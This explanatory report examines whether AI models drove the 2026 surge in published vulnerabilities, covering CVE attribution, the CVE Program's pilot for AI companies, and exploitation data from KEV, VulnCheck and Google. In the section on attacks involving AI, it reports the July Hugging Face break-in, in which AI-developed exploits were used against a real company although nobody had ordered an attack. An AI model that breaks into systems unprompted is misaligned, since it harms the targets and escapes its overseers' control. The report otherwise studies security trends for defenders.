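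Bressers's claim is probably right if he meant the rise since April, given this evidence and the fact that record-keeping changes don't explain the later months. It is less certain that AI accounts for a majority of *all* CVEs, because publishers were already issuing thousands a month before the models were of much use. VulnCheck also has some financial interest in the answer, because it sells data that helps customers cope with large numbers of vulnerabilities.

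A fairly cheap survey could measure how often AI contributes to the discovery of vulnerabilities. Researchers could draw 400 CVEs at random from one month and ask the finders whether they had used an AI model, and for what. The result would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The main difficulty is that some companies would refuse to answer, perhaps including those that use AI the most. Nobody seems to have published such a survey.

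### Four causes behind "due to AI"

Suppose the survey found that AI tools had played a part in 70% of new CVEs. It would still not show that the models had improved. At least four different changes can raise the number of flaws that people find with AI:

- **A more capable model** finds flaws that an older one would miss at the same cost.
- **More money** pays for more searches with any model.
- **Better tooling** points the model at the right code, lets it test its guesses and removes duplicates.
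- **More people looking** brings searches to software that nobody had examined closely before.

These causes multiply each other's effects, so there is often no one correct way to divide the credit. For example, a company that finds 100 flaws a year might switch to a model that finds twice as many flaws per dollar, and also spend five times as much. If returns don't diminish, it would then find 1,000 a year. The new model alone would have added 100 flaws and the extra money alone would have added 400, while the remaining 400 needed both. An analyst could fairly credit the model with anything from 100 to 500 of the 900 extra flaws.

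Project Glasswing changed several of these things at once. Partners received a stronger model, a share of up to $100 million in credits to run it, and a good reason to assign staff to the work. To isolate the effect of the model, Anthropic would have had to give some similar organisations the same credits for Opus 4.6.

Mozilla is the best-documented of the suppliers whose counts jumped, and all four causes seem to have played a part there. By mid-May, its CVEs were up 157% on the previous year. Anthropic's researchers first searched Firefox from outside, then Mozilla's engineers built their own harness, and later a stronger model arrived. Mozilla published 176 CVEs from January to April, 103 more than in the same months a year earlier. According to Sonatype, the 28 CVEs credited to Anthropic in February and March all came from Opus 4.6, so more than a quarter of the increase came from an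 older model that ordinary customers could use. However, the people running it were specialists, and few customers could have matched them.

Money and people may explain more of Apache's rise in disclosed vulnerabilities than the strength of the model. The foundation took part in Glasswing, and Anthropic also donated $1.5 million to help its maintainers respond to the new volume of reports. Paying people to handle reports can raise the number of published CVEs even if nobody searches any harder. Sunkavally found a 13-year-old flaw in ActiveMQ with a couple of basic prompts. He has Claude take a first pass over any code he examines, and part of Apache's rise could come from more researchers routinely doing the same.

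Much less is known about how the Chrome and VMware flaws were found. Google had access to Mythos Preview and to strong models of its own. Garrity suspects it used a combination of these but found no confirmation of which tools it used. Broadcom, which owns VMware, was a launch partner, but Garrity's analysis has no information about how the company found the flaws. In both cases, access to Mythos Preview is only a reason to suspect that the model contributed.

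Better tools can lead to fewer reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Those 99 were probably more useful to maintainers than the thousands would have been, but an analyst who counted reports would see a fall.

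The mix of causes also affects whether the rise will continue. If spending explains most of it, discoveries should slow when companies cut their budgets or Glasswing's credits run out, even if models keep improving. If better models explain most of it, the count could keep growing on a flat budget until flaws become scarce.

### Comparing partners with similar companies

An analyst could try to isolate the effect of Mythos Preview by comparing Glasswing's partners with similar companies that lacked access. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Because CVE counts tend to grow in proportion to their size, ratios work better here than subtraction:

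effect = (partners' CVEs after ÷ before) / (non-partners' CVEs after ÷ before)

If partners went from 100 CVEs a month to 400, while similar non-partners went from 100 to 250, the effect would be 4 divided by 2.5, or 1.6. Partners would have published 60% more CVEs than if their output had grown at the non-partners' rate. The method cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as cheaper AI tools or easier access to CVE identifiers.

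To make the groups similar, the analyst would match each partner with a company that makes the same kind of product and published about as many CVEs in 2025. Cisco, for example, should be matched with another maker of network equipment. The "before" period should end in February 2026, because partners were already using the model in March, and each period should cover several months so that quarterly updates don't dominate the counts. The two groups' CVE counts should also have grown at about the same rate beforehand. If the partners' counts were already growing faster in 2025, the comparison would wrongly attribute that difference to the model.

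Poleg's data can be used for a very rough comparison of launch partners with other organisations. Serious CVEs from the 20 large organisations that Poleg tracks grew 5.5-fold between July 2025 and July 2026, compared with about 2.5-fold for everyone else, a ratio of 2.2. But fewer than half of the 20 were launch partners, and the rest of the industry is not a well-matched comparison group. Individual companies also don't consistently show the expected faster growth among launch partners. By mid-May, CVEs were up 37% at Palo Alto Networks, a launch partner, and 132% at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which was not on the launch list.

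A more careful version would still be biased by how Anthropic chose its partners. It picked organisations that maintain critical software, many of which have large security teams and would probably have adopted AI tools quickly anyway. Matching on past CVE counts would remove only part of this bias.

Non-partners also had AI tools. The Stack reports that OpenAI gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to a group that included the Glasswing partners CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Nvidia, and Oracle, which was not a launch partner. Oracle later published some of the largest updates of the year. A simple comparison of partners with non-partners would count Oracle as a company without access, which would make Mythos Preview look less effective. At most, the comparison could measure the advantage of Mythos Preview over other AI tools, not the effect of AI as a whole.

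Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers. This raised the vulnerability counts of organisations that had never had access to the model, which makes them harder to distinguish from those that had.

Timing may be the hardest problem to fix. Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations on 2 June, 56 days after the launch, but many flaws take up to 90 days to become public. Some of the original non-partners therefore gained access before much of the partners' early work reached the CVE list. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) reports that Anthropic merged Glasswing and another programme into three access tiers in October. This further blurred the distinction between partners and non-partners.

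A better design would compare the organisations that joined in April with those that joined in the June expansion. Anthropic selected both groups, so they should resemble each other more than partners resemble the rest of the industry. If the model made a large difference, the April group's discoveries should have risen about two months earlier. This comparison would work best with a full list of who joined when and the dates on which companies found each flaw, which only the companies have.

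### The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies

The CVE Program has begun giving AI companies a more direct role. At a conference on 14 April, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, the US agency that funds the programme, said AI companies "should be better represented" in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By August the programme had made OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNAs for flaws that their models find in certain software. This role was new even for OpenAI, whose policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers only flaws in its own products.

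The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the rules for an initial period of six months, followed by a formal review. A participating company must have people validate each finding, provide evidence that others can reproduce, check for duplicates, and propose a fix where feasible. It must not assign a CVE to a flaw that matters only in a set-up that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. That rule should block many of the kinds of reports that curl's developers complain about.

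The company cannot assign a CVE if the product's maker is a CNA. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company must first try to work with that CNA. Otherwise, it must tell the maker about the flaw and let the maker choose a CNA, but it may publish the record itself if no other CNA has done so within 72 hours.

The pilot's main benefit for attribution is that every CVE record identifies the CNA that assigned it, so an analyst could count the records from Anthropic and OpenAI automatically, without relying on the credits field. But its scope excludes most of the software behind the 2026 rise, because Google, Broadcom, Apache, Mozilla, Microsoft, Oracle and Linux all assign their own CVEs. The pilot also doesn't cover flaws that customers find with the companies' models, so the record of Sunkavally's discovery would look the same as before.

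The pilot could lead analysts to overestimate two companies' share of discoveries if it makes their findings easy to count while those of AISLE, XBOW and everyone using open-weight models remain hard to count. It could also raise the total number of CVEs, because it asks participants to obtain one for every qualifying flaw they disclose, however mild. Some of the flaws that Anthropic has disclosed only through GitHub advisories might then enter the CVE list, even though they would not be new discoveries.

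The pilot's rules do not require companies to record which model found a flaw or how much the search cost. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August, the Board assigned a small group to review credit, duplicates and scope, and to recommend changes or confirm that none are needed.

A short addition to the record format would help more than a new kind of CNA. It could record whether a model first noticed the flaw, which version it was, and whether the person running it worked for the software's maker, an AI company or neither. Some finders would leave it blank, and companies that sell AI tools would have a reason to exaggerate their tools' role. But if every CNA offered the same few options, an analyst could at least see whether new models led to more discoveries within a few months of their release, and whether the growth came from software makers checking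 their own code or from outsiders.

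## Checking the measures against real attacks

Exploit scores and CVE counts don't measure danger directly, because a flaw does no harm until an attacker uses it. Both rose steeply in 2026. Attackers also exploited more flaws than in 2025, but in most datasets that number grew more slowly than the number of published CVEs. There is little evidence so far that criminals or spies used exploits written by AI.

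### How anyone knows that attackers use a flaw

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the best-known list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It adds a flaw once it has evidence of real attacks. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, notes that the catalogue counts distinct flaws, not attacks or breaches, so a flaw used against one company counts the same as one used against ten thousand. CISA also adds flaws some time after attacks begin, so it may later add some that were disclosed this autumn.

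CISA's catalogue misses many exploited flaws. VulnCheck keeps a larger list drawn from many more sources, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws whose exploitation became known between January and June. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of them against its decoys, which are vulnerable computers it puts online to attract attacks. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

Decoys also miss many attacks. According to Zero Day Clock, the internet-facing decoys it draws on have picked up only a quarter of the flaws in the KEV catalogue. They picked up 45% of those in network devices, 2% of those in operating systems and none of Apple's. A decoy that waits for connections can't detect an attacker who emails a malicious file to one person. An exploit used quietly against a few victims may never appear on any list.

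The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by FIRST, forecasts attacks instead. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* describes an EPSS score as a modelled probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. If the scores are accurate, attackers should exploit about ten of every hundred flaws scored at 10% in that time. The scores help a security team decide what to patch first, but the model is trained on past attacks. If AI let attackers exploit kinds of flaw they used to ignore, the scores for those flaws would be too low until the training data included enough new cases. EPSS therefore can't show whether attacks have increased.

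### What Google found

Google Threat Intelligence Group compared disclosure and exploitation from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives the fullest account of the results. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities among those disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is 17.6 a month, up from 10.6, a rise of about 67%. (Woollacott gives Google's increase as almost 100%, perhaps because that figure covers different months.) Attackers still used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

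The increase seems to have come entirely from flaws that meet Google's strict definition of high-risk. Google counted 28 exploited high-risk flaws in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. If the totals of 127 and 141 exploited flaws include these, attackers exploited an average of 8.25 other flaws a month in both periods.

Google attributes the growth mainly to attackers quickly exploiting published flaws (n-days), and less to flaws exploited before the software's maker knew about them (zero-days). Its figures only partly support this. In an earlier review, Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days for 2025, or 7.5 a month, and the 2026 average was 11 a month. If both counts cover the same kinds of cases, zero-days supplied about half of the seven extra exploited flaws a month. N-days did grow faster in percentage terms, from about three a month to between six and seven.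 Google warns that its zero-day counts include only detected and disclosed cases, and that it revises them as past incidents come to light.

VulnCheck's data also show a rise in n-day exploitation. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) reported 884 exploited flaws for 2025. Attackers first used 80 of those between one and 31 days after publication, compared with 75 in the first half of 2026 alone, nearly twice the pace. Over the same period, the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, so VulnCheck's data don't show the rise in zero-days that Google's do.

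The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. The security company Rapid7 reports an average of three days for high-severity flaws in the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The 80-day figure is so much higher partly because VulnCheck's list includes flaws that attackers first used years after publication.

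Google also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest.

| | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker run code over a network | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder, presumably high risk or above | 3% | 3% |

AI-found flaws were more often medium-risk and less often low-risk, but they were no more likely to be in the group that drove the rise in exploitation. Google thinks the difference in risk is mostly because researchers tend to have AI agents check infrastructure and sensitive security boundaries. The comparison leaves out many AI discoveries, partly because cloud providers often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE.

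### Whether exploitation kept pace with disclosure

VulnCheck's exploited share, the number of newly exploited flaws divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period, was 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Cornelißen reports that it was still about 1.4% in mid-November.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady while disclosures rise, defenders have more flaws to fix urgently. At a share of 1.4%, attackers exploit 700 of 50,000 CVEs and 1,400 of 100,000, so the urgent work doubles. If attackers can instead use only a fixed number of flaws, the count stays at 700 and the share falls to 0.7%.

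Most of the data fall between these two patterns. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a technology site's own count of the KEV catalogue, provides monthly figures. Some of the CVE figures in the table rely on Epoch AI's totals, so those growth rates are approximate.

| Exploited flaws counted by | Periods compared | Growth in exploited flaws | Growth in CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly average, 2025 and January–August 2026 | 67% | 90% |
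| VulnCheck | Second half of 2025 and first half of 2026 | 10% | 45% |
| CISA, reported by Hinton | Year on year, to October 2026 | 37% | 105% |
| CISA, counted by KBY Technologies | 1 January to 27 November, 2025 and 2026 | 45% | 150% |
| VulnCheck, reported by Cornelißen | Monthly average, January–June and July–mid-November 2026 | 135% | 150% |

In the first four rows, exploitation grew between a quarter and three quarters as much as publication. Only in the last row did the two grow at close to the same rate, and that row depends on a single total of 1,363 exploited flaws by mid-November. Zero Day Clock, which merges VulnCheck's list with several others, had only 674 by the end of August, so about half of the 1,363 would have had to be added in the following eleven weeks. VulnCheck may have added many older cases at once, or the two trackers may count differently.

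The KEV catalogue grew faster in the autumn, though not as sharply as CVE publication. From January to July, CISA added 172 flaws, compared with 152 in the same months of 2025. From August to 27 November it added 152, compared with 72. CVE publication in those later months was roughly four times the 2025 level, so the share of published flaws listed as exploited still fell. The number of entries that CISA marks as used in ransomware attacks didn't grow over the year, at 28 compared with 29.

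Zero Day Clock argues against dividing exploited flaws by CVEs, because wider access to CVE numbering raises the number of CVEs but has no effect on attackers. Linux is an extreme case because even routine fixes get CVEs. Trend Micro (2026) estimates that about 0.02% of more than 5,800 Linux kernel CVEs have been exploited, or roughly one flaw. That looks too low, since CISA added nine kernel flaws to its catalogue in 2026 alone, but nine would still be less than 0.2%.

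The share of flaws that are exploited also depends heavily on the definition. VulnCheck's 884 exploited flaws equal about 1.8% of the CVEs published in 2025, but many of the 884 were older. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that 422 of the flaws published that year, about 1%, had been exploited by the time of the count. Trend Micro cites an EPSS estimate that attackers eventually use about 5% of all CVEs. The number of exploited flaws, tracked over time from one source, is a better guide than any of these percentages.

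### Whether attackers want the additional flaws

Severity helps predict which flaws attackers will use. Zero Day Clock finds that they use about 2.7% of critical flaws within 90 days of publication, compared with 0.92% of high-severity ones. The count of serious CVEs is therefore a better proxy for danger than the count of all CVEs, though it still consists mostly of flaws that attackers don't use in that period.

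In May, Gamblin forecast that GitHub would add 7,773 records from May to December and that 47 of them (0.6%) would need urgent action. For VulnCheck, he forecast 22 urgent records out of 3,027 (0.7%). He counted a record as urgent if it was in the KEV catalogue or had an EPSS score above 10%.

Gamblin's figure for VulnCheck, 22 over the next eight months, is probably too low. VulnCheck had issued the CVEs for 34 of the 495 flaws on its own exploited list for the first half of the year. CISA's catalogue omits most of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck finds, so a test based on that catalogue will miss them too. Gamblin's estimate also doesn't cover the large batches from software makers that drove the later rise.

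Microsoft's batches of fixes suggest that attackers had already exploited few of those flaws. The September release covered 975 vulnerabilities, three of which attackers had exploited, and the October release covered 1,415, with one exploited. Before June, Microsoft had averaged about 100 vulnerabilities a month, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from Cisco's threat-research unit Talos. The exploitation counts date from when Microsoft released the fixes, so they exclude any attacks that began later.

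VulnCheck also checked 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. It concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others, because the rate for all flaws is 1.4%. But the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws, and it falls to about 1.0% when flaws published more than a year before the first known attack are excluded. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, which is too wide a range to tell whether attackers favour them.

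### Attacks that involved AI

The best-established case of AI-developed exploits working against a real company is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself disclosed. It shows that models can do this outside a test, although nobody had ordered an attack.

Attackers have used flaws that AI found. An AI agent from Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which was disclosed in February. Greig reports that Google saw one group exploit it within four days and five more within a week. The intruders stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners. Google's observations are strong evidence that the attacks happened, but they don't show that any of the six groups used AI to write the exploit. The same is true for the one flaw from Anthropic's ledger that VulnCheck has confirmed as exploited.

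Google suspects that AI is helping attackers turn published fixes into exploits, though its researchers write only that "it is possible" that attackers find this easier than discovering new zero-days. The growth in n-day attacks and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 both fit that explanation. But even without AI, attackers would have more published flaws to choose from.

Rapid7 found that attackers used AI operationally in 8% of the threat reports it tracked, Pogorelec writes. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets, while AI helped make tactical decisions and carry them out. That help could include writing exploits, but the 8% figure doesn't measure exploit writing. It is also a share of published reports rather than of attacks, and investigators may often be unable to tell whether an intruder used a model. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says the boom in discovery is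 real but that a matching boom in exploitation "hasn't materialized". That is fair if he means growth on the same scale, though Google's and CISA's counts do show an increase in exploitation.

Public exploit code is no better as evidence. By mid-August, VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups, about 40% above the 2025 pace. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws. The most common reason for rejecting a GitHub submission was that it contained no exploit code.

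### Why neither measure predicts attacks

A benchmark score measures what a model can do, but attackers can benefit only from models they can use. Defenders had Mythos Preview first, and comparable open-weight models came out months later. April's jump in scores could therefore have led to more fixes well before it led to more attacks.

Each new CVE can also make users safer or less safe. If a company finds and fixes a flaw and every user installs the update, attackers lose an opportunity. Until users install it, though, the published fix helps attackers. Rapid7 found that 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week of disclosure. A thousand fixes that install automatically may create less danger than one fix for a network device that administrators take a month to update.

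Attackers also need a way to reach the flaw and a reason to exploit it. Of the 43 serious flaws that Rapid7 saw newly exploited in the third quarter, 34 needed neither a login nor any action by a user. Many of the flaws in CVE counts and exploit tests are harder to use. A kernel flaw, for example, may be useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Hinton reports Talos's explanation that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and that they reuse the same ones against many organisations.

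The autumn rise in the KEV catalogue is the strongest sign so far that this may be changing. It began in August, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The timing is consistent with attackers gaining a capable model that they could run without supervision, but it is equally consistent with the record number of disclosures that summer. CISA's entries don't record how attackers developed their exploits, so we can't use the catalogue to distinguish between these explanations.
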